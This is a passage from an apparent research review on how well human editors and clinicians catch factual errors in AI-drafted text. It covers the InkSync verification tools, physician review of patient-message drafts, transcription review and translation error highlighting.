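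The result is good evidence that pointing works better than describing when people know exactly what they want. The instructions specified the change in every task, such as replacing five marked words with synonyms, and the researchers had made sure that GPT-3.5 could do it. Participants never had to judge whether a new claim was true. The study had no manual version, so it can't show whether either interface was faster than typing five synonyms by hand. For accuracy, participants rated how close they had come to the target, giving DirectGPT 4.84 out of 5 and the replica 3.89.

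Participants' comments do bear on errors, though. With the replica, the model returned the whole passage, and participants struggled to tell whether it had changed anything beyond what they had asked for. One called verifying this "basically impossible". Limiting the change to the selected words removes that problem, but the model can still invent a fact within the selection.

When the task is more open-ended, the time savings shrink or disappear. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote short essays with suggestions that appeared in the text when they paused. The median participant took about a quarter of the essay from the model but saved only about 24 seconds, or 10% of the writing time. Suggestions were on the screen for almost two minutes in total, and people read them instead of writing. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), nine of the ten participants took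 longer to write replies to hate speech with the assistant, and the average time rose by 54%. Other people rated the assisted replies higher, so the extra time may have gone into comparing and revising suggestions, but the software didn't log enough detail to show whether it did.

Professional translators have long worked in a similar way, by correcting a machine's draft. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors speeds this up. In the main task, 24 professionals corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights, two groups saw highlights from different automatic methods, and the fourth saw highlights on passages that other professionals had changed beforehand, which is about as good as highlights can get. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the translator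 and the text. Two-thirds of the translators with highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts.

In that experiment, Sarti and colleagues first ranked the translators by speed and spread fast and slow ones evenly over the groups. Afterwards, everyone worked without highlights again, which gave each person a baseline. When people differ this much, researchers who skip these steps can easily attribute the editors' speed to the interface. In the InkSync comparison, Laban and colleagues gave each participant three versions in random order, which helps, but they had no baseline for each person.

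*Say it or AI it* (2025) compared three hands-free ways of correcting text in virtual reality. When the correction involved several words, the faster modes were less accurate. The AI mode took 26 seconds on average, the voice mode 34 and a mode called Toggle 40. The semantic error rate, which measures how far the meaning was off, was 0.32 with AI, 0.12 with voice and 0.06 with Toggle.

### Feeling involved in a shared editor

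A combined interface could also help by keeping people engaged with the text so that they notice more. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) studied engagement, but not whether people noticed more. At a museum event in Sydney, 23 visitors wrote very short science fiction stories with GPT-3.5. Twelve had only a chat window, and eleven also had an editor in which both they and the model could change the text.

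People with the shared editor more often said the story contained their own words, and less often that the AI had done most of the work. None of the differences on the rating scales was statistically significant, and the clearest contrast was in how participants described their roles. Those with only chat tended to say they had supplied ideas and instructions. One compared this to handing over a cake recipe and letting someone else bake.

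In a follow-up, 25 people used an improved editor built on GPT-4o, this time with no comparison group. Most enjoyed using it, but several complained that they couldn't see what the model had changed. One person who had asked for a grammar check wanted a list of the changes to double-check them, and another could no longer tell which parts of the text were theirs.

Ocampo and colleagues studied fiction, which has few facts to get wrong, and measured neither errors nor speed, so their results don't show that a shared editor makes anyone a better checker. The complaints do suggest that putting chat and document side by side isn't enough for checking. InkSync's combined interface also marks each change until the user decides on it, a feature the editors in this study lacked. Without such marks, someone might feel very involved in a text and still overlook a sentence the model has changed.

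### Drafts that cost more to fix than to write

Participants in the email task started with a template that they had to improve anyway. Doctors answering patients' messages, by contrast, can often write two sentences of their own instead of correcting a model's draft, so a bad draft can waste their time. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the time lost, using data from a large rural health system in the United States.

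The researchers collected 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies, a number that featured prominently in news about the study, but they used almost all of the pairs to train models. The evaluation used three smaller sets, two with 300 messages and one with 100. For each message, a judge model compared the draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted the sentences that matched and those the clinician would have to add or delete. No clinician edited a draft, and nobody measured any time.

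From these counts, Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26%, but the figure depends on the baseline. If a clinician wants to send 10 sentences and gets a draft of 20, of which 4 match, they have to delete 16 sentences and add 6, a total of 22 changes. This example is close to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the study. The paper's formula compares those 22 changes with the 30 needed to delete the whole draft and write all 10 sentences, which gives a reduction of 27%. But a clinician starting with an empty page would only have to write 10 sentences. Deleting is quicker than writing, so 22 changes may not take longer than 10, but the count doesn't show that the draft saves time.

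Gemini's score comes from the smallest set, whose messages were partly synthetic. On 300 real messages, the three smaller models in the study scored between 9% and 14% on average, depending on how the researchers had adapted them.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because clinicians differ so much from each other. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. An accurate, sensible draft can therefore still score badly, and most of the predicted edits are matters of preference rather than corrections of false statements. A more worrying difference was that only 2% of drafts from models without adaptation included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman who took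 a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

According to the same article, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing. This is a reasonable inference from the counts, but the researchers didn't measure editing time and leave that to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the physician has to change less than 30% of the text. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) has a similar gap. Clinicians in that study thought drafts from two hospital-run models would need less editing than those from Epic, a supplier of medical-record software,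 but this was their impression from 51 messages, and the researchers call for further studies of whether the drafts save any work.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest newer counterpart to the InkSync study, since it compares manual work with two interfaces and rates the accuracy of the results. The experiment also timed the doctors. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, and each question got three answers: one that a doctor wrote from scratch, one that began as a GPT-4o draft a doctor could edit directly, and one that a doctor could change only by giving the model instructions. Two other doctors then rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likely harm without knowing how it was written.

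| Way of answering | Average time | Time when the doctor changed the draft | Drafts changed | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 s | – | – | 14 of 144 |
| Editing the draft directly | 28 s | 50 s | 34 of 144 | 7 of 144 |
| Instructing the model | 46 s | 85 s | 51 of 144 | 5 of 144 |

Here the handwritten answers came out worst, the opposite of what the InkSync counts suggest. Raters also found them significantly less accurate and less complete than the other two kinds. One reason is probably that they were short, at about 90 characters each, while the answers based on drafts were almost four times as long. One short answer that raters considered harmful told the patient that complete bed rest wasn't recommended and that they could resume their daily activities, without mentioning any limits. GPT-4o's drafts were mostly accurate, so a doctor who left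 them unchanged usually sent something acceptable. An editor who gets worse drafts, or who knows less about the subject than these surgeons, can't count on the same result.

The time saved came almost entirely from drafts that doctors left alone. Editing a draft took them about as long as writing an answer, and giving the model instructions took much longer. In the direct-editing condition, doctors left 110 drafts unchanged and spent about 21 seconds on each, slightly longer than it takes to read about 60 words once. In five cases the model did something other than what the doctor had asked, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The interface highlighted each change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

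The doctors did catch some serious errors. One draft answer said that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a doctor corrected it to say that some steps do use needles. Across both conditions with drafts, the doctors corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times. But Sharma and colleagues hadn't established beforehand which drafts contained errors, so nobody knows how many there were to catch. The share of errors prevented is therefore unknown, as it was in the first InkSync study.

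The doctors knew about some of the problems they let through. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but left the sentence unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

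## What editors believe they catch and what they catch

The doctor who let "a week" stand in the advice on hair washing had noticed the problem and decided it was minor. Other editors never notice the false statement. Most studies count only whether the error stays in the text, but the two cases need different remedies. Highlighting the sentence could help an editor who read past the error, but would do little for one who had noticed it but was short of time. Editors can also misjudge how many errors they catch, and those who believe they catch nearly everything have little reason to use checking aids or ask for a second reader.

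### Faulty drafts sent to patients

The 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine, mentioned earlier, in which four of 18 drafts were faulty, gives some of the clearest figures on missed factual errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited AI-written replies to patients' online messages in a simulation.

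The physicians had to check the drafts in different ways to catch the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, which a careful reader could spot. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, so the physician had to know the current guidance or look it up. A third did not convey the urgency of signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth case, a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. That advice could be accurate for stomach viruses, so the physician had to go back to the patient's message and make their own diagnosis to see the error.

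Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Together, the physicians corrected at most 26 of the 80 faulty drafts they saw, or about a third. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and the others averaged little more than one each.

Depending on the draft, seven to nine physicians sent the faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the message but left the error in. Changing something as small as the greeting may make people feel that they have reviewed the text.

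Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen had sent at least one error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one. We can't tell from these answers how many errors they thought they had missed. Most of the drafts were fine, and some physicians may have meant that the drafts were safe because a doctor reads them before they go out. But the physicians in this experiment let most of the errors through.

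Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have missed errors because they became less vigilant when most drafts contained none, read the drafts as confirming what they already thought, or were tired and overworked. The results don't show which of these explanations apply. The misspelled drug name suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the whole problem, because physicians know the names of common drugs. Some may have seen the typo and left it because they assumed the patient would understand, and the count of uncorrected drafts would include them along with those who overlooked it.

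Medical Economics mentions no group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft, so it is unclear how many of the errors were due to the AI. A physician writing without a draft could also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach virus or give last year's vaccination advice. The sample is also small, and if 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

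Physicians in practice can also ignore a draft they don't like. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. A physician who picks out the occasional good draft may well send fewer errors than one who must work through 18 in a row. The review also found that many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

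### Noticing errors and leaving them in

In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants knew the assistant made mistakes. Whenever they pressed Tab, it offered up to five continuations of the letter. The researchers had GPT-3.5 put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of the five. Half of the 48 participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produces suggestions.

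In interviews afterwards, people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes, though the paper attributes this to "all participants" in one place and "most" in another. Some said they had avoided the faulty suggestions, and others said they had accepted one and then removed the error. Nobody described accepting a mistake and leaving it in, but some people appear to have done so, judging by the records of what they accepted.

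The participants who had learned how the assistant works left more errors than the other group. The difference in errors per word, as counted by the commercial grammar checker Grammarly, was 0.67 standard deviations. At that size, a random letter from the group that had learned about the assistant would have more errors per word than a random letter from the other group about 68% of the time. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since people who understand a system should be better at supervising it. They suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much, or that these participants paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar.

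There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that explaining a model to editors makes them careless. In a pilot with eight people, 22% of the suggestions that the short-video group accepted contained mistakes, compared with 11% for the long-video group. In the main study, the long-video group had the higher percentage, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.084). Grammarly's count of mistakes did differ significantly between the groups, but it included mistakes that people typed themselves, and only 42% of the long-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the short-video group. Native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted.

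The interviews are more useful here than the difference between the groups. Knowing that the assistant made mistakes did not keep all of them out of the letters. Participants did screen the suggestions to some extent, since both pilot groups did much better than someone choosing blindly, who would have accepted a faulty one about 40% of the time. But an editor has to notice the mistake in a particular suggestion while they like its wording and have 20 minutes to finish the letter.

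Rismani and colleagues chose language mistakes over factual ones because language mistakes are clear, easy to fix and leave little room for disagreement. Participants needed only to know English to recognise them. Factual errors could be easier or harder to catch, depending on the claim. An applicant would immediately notice a job they never had, but might have to look up a claim about the employer's history.

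### What people say about checking

Most people who use generative AI know that it makes mistakes, and most say they check its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do.

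Only a quarter of the 890 respondents mentioned comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine or website. The true figure may be higher, because people answered in their own words and many wrote that they check without saying how. The share was about 60% in the survey by Laban and colleagues described earlier, but their respondents answered a multiple-choice question, and it is easier to tick an answer that sounds responsible than to describe what one does.

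The InkSync experiments allow a rough comparison between what people say they do and what they do. If 60% of editors checked every new claim and always found the right answer, they would keep out 60% of the false suggestions even if the other editors caught none. In the second InkSync study, participants without checking aids kept out 23.4%. Some of the survey's respondents may also have been participants, because Laban and colleagues invited them to take part in the experiments.

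People may still have answered the survey honestly. They were describing their own work, where a mistake might embarrass them, whereas in the experiment they were writing to customers who didn't exist. The survey question was also about whether people verify claims, not how many they verify, so someone who looks up one claim in ten can truthfully say that they use a search engine to check.

People also choose which claims to look up, often by instinct. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. One respondent wrote that they always check unless they know enough about the subject to judge the answer themselves. Checking selectively saves time, but it can miss false claims that look plausible, such as a recommendation to visit a zoo that has closed. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something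 suspicious may skip the check when the only errors are ones they can't spot.

Those who don't check gave reasons that would also apply to many editors. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter much. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. Reminding these people that AI makes mistakes would probably change little, because they have already weighed the risk against the effort. Respondents disliked such reminders and preferred being told to double-check, and some wanted instructions on how to do it quickly. The survey measured only which messages people liked, so it doesn't show which would lead them to check more.

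In Lee and colleagues' (2025) survey of 319 knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Respondents also said that a lack of time limited their critical thinking at work. Because these are self-reports, the survey can't show whether the self-confident workers found more errors. Self-confidence could also lead people to check less, as with the respondent who skips the search when they feel able to judge an answer.

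### When reviewers remove most of the errors

Human review can work very well. The best figures come from medical notes that physicians dictated in 2016, before language models could write them. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes from two US health care organizations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care.

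| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of what was left. These are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce new errors. In a passage about clinicians editing drafts, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-drafted medical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as the effect of human review but doesn't mention the transcriptionists. The physicians' review accounts only for the fall from 14.7% to 7.8%.

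The two groups of reviewers had very different jobs. The software's text contained about 38 errors per note, counting minor ones, so transcriptionists expected to find some in almost every paragraph. Many were obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". Transcriptionists could also listen to the recording when unsure. The physicians got a clean-looking text with about two errors per note, often a day or more after dictating it. They removed 29% of all remaining errors but 49% of the clinically significant ones, so they may have concentrated on what mattered for the patient.

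Physicians left some errors that are hard to explain if they read the notes properly. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained such a blank, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all. Warning labels on sentences would not help clinicians who sign notes without reading them.

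Other errors are much easier to miss. In one recording, a physician prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The remaining instruction was readable and told the patient to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain. Even the two people the researchers trained to find errors each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found in a sample of 33 notes, although most of these were minor wording differences.

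Newer systems record the whole consultation, and a language model writes the note. In figures reported in a review by O'Kane and colleagues, the model invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and left out 3.45% of those in the transcripts. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The review concludes that human checking makes a meaningful difference, but that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

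Clinicians correct facts in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared 200 drafts from a California medical center with the versions that 73 clinicians finalized. They divided the changes into 713 passages, some of which fell into more than one category. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only 7% involved changes of tone or certainty. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

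These clinicians clearly edited content as well as wording. But some changes added detail to a statement that was already correct, such as turning "epilepsy" into "refractory focal epilepsy", so the percentages don't show how many errors the clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They didn't compare the finished notes with recordings of the consultations, so the number of errors left in the notes is unknown.

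The clinicians in California had been present at the consultation and the transcriptionists had the recording, so both groups had something to compare the draft with, unlike an editor reading about an unfamiliar zoo. Having a source can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians who missed the child's ketoacidosis had the patient's message in front of them. Reviewers need a good source and have to go back to it even when the draft sounds right.

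### How well people judge their own results

No published study seems to have compared how many factual errors editors think they missed with how many they did miss. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, especially the logic problems described earlier. People working on those with ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.5 of 20 on average, but they had solved 13.0. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment in full and adds a second one.

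Participants' estimates of how many problems they had solved varied much less than their scores. The 110 people with the lowest scores solved 10.8 problems on average and thought they had solved 15.3. The best 22 solved 16 each and thought they had solved 17.7. The two groups' scores therefore differed by 5.2 problems on average, but their estimates differed by only 2.4.

Working through the problems didn't correct their expectations either. Before starting, participants predicted they would solve 16.0 problems with ChatGPT, and afterwards their average estimate was slightly higher. They also overrated ChatGPT itself, which averaged 13.7 alone over 100 runs, about four fewer than they thought and slightly more than they achieved with its help. People may have based their estimates partly on how good they thought ChatGPT was, rather than on how each problem had gone.

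The second experiment had 452 participants and a comparison group that worked without AI. Participants could also earn extra money by judging their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The pattern was the same, so the overestimates in the first experiment probably weren't due to people answering carelessly because nothing was at stake.

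Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Their questionnaire covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI, but only technical understanding correlated with larger overestimates. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the correlation may partly reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly. Together with the cover-letter experiment, this finding is a reason not to assume that teaching editors how models work will make them better judges of their own checking. It is only weak evidence that such teaching would make them worse.

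These results may not carry over to editing. Each logic problem had exactly one right answer among the options, and the text contained everything needed to find it. An editor doesn't know how many suggestions are false, and may have to look something up to tell which ones are. Participants also had to consult ChatGPT about every problem, while an editor can write a sentence without help or dismiss a suggestion at a glance.

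The estimates also measure something different from how many errors editors think they caught. Participants estimated how many answers were right, and trust in ChatGPT could raise that number directly. An editor who trusts the model will probably expect few errors in the finished text for the same reason, but may still be right about how many they caught. For example, they may correctly remember rejecting two false claims and be wrong only in assuming there were no others.

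Ordinary editing gives people little chance to discover that mistake. Suppose an editor sees 100 suggestions, of which 10 are false, and catches three. Since nothing points to the other seven errors, the editor will probably conclude that the model is wrong 3% of the time and that they catch every error. An editor who caught eight of the 10 would put the error rate at 8%, much closer to the true 10%. The fewer errors people catch, the more reliable the model looks to them, and the less reason they see to check. This may have happened to some of the survey respondents who stopped checking because the answers kept turning out right.

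Feedback might help, judging by a study of a related task. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), researchers at Charles University in Prague showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Many started with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as that its style is rigid. With immediate feedback on their answers, they could learn to tell the texts apart and to judge their own ability more accurately. Recognising a machine's style is a different skill from recognising a false claim, and editors can get similar feedback only if somebody checks the finished text and tells them what they missed.

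## Warning about new claims, checking them and auditing the text

Software can prompt editors to check a claim before they accept or reject the suggestion, or help a second person check the finished text. The full version of InkSync does both. In the second InkSync study, Laban and colleagues measured how many false suggestions people caught with its help.

### How the three checks work

The first check is a warning on edits that GPT-4 has flagged as adding information. Laban and colleagues reasoned that a model may fail to detect that its own claim is false, but can probably detect that the claim wasn't in the author's text. The menu next to a flagged edit shows a warning about "new unverified information" and a Verify button beside Accept and Dismiss.

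To test these flags, the researchers drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged edits from the more than 12,000 that InkSync had suggested in the two studies, and labelled them by hand with the flags hidden. Their labels matched GPT-4's in 195 cases, or 97.5%. The other five were borderline, such as changing "Your dream vacation awaits!" to "Your gastronomic adventure awaits!" Even if GPT-4 had wrongly left all five unflagged, they would make up only 5% of the unflagged edits in the sample. But someone who asks for tips on an unfamiliar country will see the warning on nearly every tip, true or false, and will still have to decide which ones to look up.

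When the editor clicks Verify, GPT-4 writes one to six search queries. Clicking a query opens a Google search for it in a new tab. The editor reads the results, can label the edit "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure", and then accepts or dismisses it. InkSync doesn't determine whether the claim is true, and the editor can accept a flagged edit without checking it.

The third check, the audit, needs a record of where each character in the finished text came from. InkSync attributes the characters the editor types to the editor. It attributes the characters an accepted suggestion inserts to the model and links them to that suggestion. Whenever it saves the document, it compares the new version with the previous one, character by character, to find where the model's characters have moved. If the editor accepts "Take the children to the zoo" and then types "lovely" before "zoo", the audit will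 highlight everything except "lovely".

The auditor works on a read-only copy. Model-written passages are yellow if they contain new information and grey otherwise. The auditor can open the same kind of searches and give each passage one of the three labels, which turns it green, red or orange. The labels also appear when someone reopens the document for editing.

The warning and the audit both depend on the editor using InkSync's suggested edits. GPT-4's replies in the chat panel can contain the same facts as its suggestions. If an editor reads a fact there and types it into the email, no warning appears, and the audit treats the sentence as the editor's own. *Humanly* (2026) describes a newer writing platform that records typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and issues a certificate meant to show who wrote what and with which tools. An auditor could use such a record to decide which sentences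 to check, but not to tell which are false.

### The second InkSync study

Thirty-five participants each had three tasks of about six minutes, including an introduction. They customized one email with the chat panel alone and a second with the warnings and searches added. They then audited an email that a participant had edited in one of those two tasks. Chat was the only tool that suggested edits.

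The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers chose because US office workers were less likely to know them than Paris or New York. For every second chat reply, GPT-4 received the altered prompt, which asked for subtle errors and included examples from the first study. As a result, about half of the suggestions were false. The researchers wanted errors that a Google search would expose, such as a wrong origin for the rice dish nasi goreng. The averages per participant were as follows.

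| | First email, chat only | Second email, with warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages exchanged | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| True suggestions | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| False suggestions | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started | 0 | 2.1 |
| False suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Prevented share | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The share of errors prevented almost doubled, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). When the researchers repeated the test on smaller samples of their data, they needed at least 28 participants to reach significance, so the study's 35 participants were enough, but not by much.

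The results don't include how many true suggestions participants dismissed, so the gain could partly reflect a greater readiness to reject suggestions.

However, the checks alone could explain the gain. Suppose half of the 2.1 checks were on false suggestions, participants dismissed every false suggestion they checked, and they treated unchecked suggestions as they had in the first email. They would then have kept out about 49% of the false suggestions, slightly more than they actually kept out. If that is roughly what happened, the checks worked well but participants made too few of them.

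In the survey at the end, participants rated the accuracy of the system's information 3.2 out of 5, just above the midpoint. Laban and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were aware of the errors. Yet without the warnings, participants had accepted about three-quarters of the false suggestions. They may have become aware of the errors too late to help with the first email, because they answered the survey after two tasks in which they had looked claims up. The rating therefore doesn't show what they believed while editing without help.

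Participants rated the warnings 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and the suggested searches 4.3 for helpfulness. They were less sure that the searches were sufficient (3.8), so some claims probably needed further searching. They opened at least one suggested search in 94% of checks.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

In the InkSync study, verification reduced the number of false edits accepted per email from 2.3 to 1.7, or by 26%, not by the 44% given in the paper's introduction. The 44% appears to be the share of false suggestions that participants kept out with help, which was 43.5%. They kept out 23.4% even without help.

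The paper's conclusion describes the whole system as helping people detect and avoid three times as many errors, which is correct only if the audit is included. Warnings and searches raised the share of errors that people prevented or detected from 23.4% to 43.5%, a factor of 1.9. When an audit followed, the share reached 73%, or 3.1 times the original 23.4%.

Warnings and searches keep some false suggestions out of the email, while auditing only marks those already in it. Of 100 false suggestions, about 77 would end up in the text without any help, and about 57 with warnings and searches. An auditor would then mark about 30 of those 57 as incorrect and miss the other 27. The 30 would stay in the email, marked in red, because the auditor's view doesn't allow changes. The customer would receive all 57 unless someone reopened the document and removed the marked ones, a step the study didn't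 include.

These numbers are rough because the audited emails weren't typical. The researchers chose emails with at least five accepted suggestions, some true and some false, so that auditors would have something to find. Participants saw only about six suggestions per email on average, so the audited emails probably came from people who accepted most suggestions. Auditors may do better or worse on emails by more selective editors, which would contain fewer errors.

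### The time it takes to check

Checks took 44 seconds on average, from the click on Verify to the label, and 80% took less than a minute. At that rate, checking all 6.2 suggestions for the second email would take about four and a half of the five minutes available, so participants could hardly have checked everything and still done the task. They started 2.1 checks, which would take about a minute and a half.

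The 44-second average may not describe checking during editing very well. Participants started more than 500 checks in the study, but only about 74 were for the second email (35 people with 2.1 checks each). The rest must have come mainly from the audits, at about 12 per person. Twelve 44-second checks would take almost nine minutes, but the audit lasted five, so auditors probably had several checks open at once and spent less than 44 seconds working on each. Someone who is also trying to finish an email could spend longer on each check, since they have to find their place again after each search.

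The claims were also easy to check, because the researchers had asked for errors that a search would expose. Checking takes longer when the evidence is harder to find or the consequences are serious. In simulations covered by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

Whether people think checking is worth the time probably depends on how often they find an error. When half of all suggestions are false, someone who checks at random finds a false one about every minute and a half. If one in 20 were false, finding one would take 20 checks, or nearly 15 minutes. An editor who looked up 10 claims and found them all correct might reasonably stop.

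### Reasons the gain could be smaller elsewhere

All participants edited the first email without help and the second with it, and Laban and colleagues describe no group that worked in the opposite order. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to practice. Participants exchanged more messages with the chat panel while editing the second email, perhaps because they had become quicker with it, which could have left more time for checking. Those who had noticed an error in the first email may also have become more suspicious, with or without a warning. Tiredness, however, would have made them worse at checking the second email. If half of the participants had started with the warnings, the study could have separated these effects from the effect of the warnings.

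The introduction to the second task may also have contributed. It presumably explained the warnings and the Verify button, and people who learn about the button also learn that the editor's suggestions can be wrong. An employer who introduces the feature gets this benefit on the first day, but the study was too short to show whether it lasts. People may stop noticing the warnings after a few weeks if most of the flagged suggestions are correct.

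The high share of false suggestions probably favoured the checking aids, because half of the checks could be expected to find an error. The unfamiliar destinations probably did too, because someone who knows Malaysia well would reject more false suggestions unaided, leaving fewer for the warnings to help catch. The documents in the two studies were also short, between 100 and 400 words, so participants could keep the whole text in view while they checked.

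### Rewordings that get no warning

The warning appears on edits that add claims. GPT-4 is instructed not to flag "a rephrasing of a fact already in the document", but GPT-4 also classifies which edits are only rephrasings. For example, if it shortens "children under six enter free" to "children enter free", it will probably classify the edit as a rephrasing. The editor then sees no warning or Verify button for that edit, and has less reason to look closely than if no suggestions carried warnings.

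The audit doesn't fill this gap because it can't highlight a deletion. If the model had reworded the sentence instead, the audit would mark the new words grey, the colour for passages without new information. An auditor short of time would sensibly start with the yellow passages.

The 97.5% agreement doesn't show how often edits distort facts already in the draft. Few of the 200 edits are likely to have done so, and someone who labels edits for new information may not notice that an old fact has changed. The altered prompt in the second study was meant to produce false recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about false rewordings. Software could check for false rewordings separately by comparing names, numbers, negations and conditions in the old and new wording. This doesn't need a web search, since the correct version is in the author's draft.

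### Highlighting errors in translations

Professional translators routinely face this kind of error because they correct a machine's text against an original. In the experiment described earlier, Sarti and colleagues measured how many errors translators corrected and how fast they worked. They planted 13 serious errors in the machine translations by hand, for example by reversing a negation, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym. Each of the four groups had six translators, and one group saw no highlights. Afterwards, other professionals marked the errors that remained in a random sample of 148 passages.

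| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Other translators' corrections | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| The translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| A trained error detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

The share of planted errors that professional translators missed fell from 56% without highlights to about 40% with them. This is some of the best evidence that highlighting in an editor reduces missed errors, and the gain is similar in size to InkSync's. But even with highlights and the original text beside them, the translators missed more than a third of the serious errors.

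The highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors, but translators who saw them corrected no more errors than translators whose highlights covered fewer than two-thirds. The highlights may have helped partly by making people more careful in general. Translators may also have learned to ignore some of them. Several complained that the highlights often marked correct text, and one called them more of "an eye distraction".

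The results were less encouraging for major errors that weren't planted. Italian translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more of these errors in the text than those without highlights, and the Dutch results were mixed. Only three translators worked in each language with each kind of highlight, so the differences may come from individuals. Still, the results for the planted errors don't establish that highlighting makes the whole text more accurate.

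The trained detector failed to highlight one of the planted errors, an addition, in either language. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only half of those with the detector's highlights did. Similarly, people using Word's spell-checker found fewer of the errors that it had missed. However, this is a single error, and the translators with the detector's highlights did slightly better than those without any on a corrupted acronym that the detector also missed.

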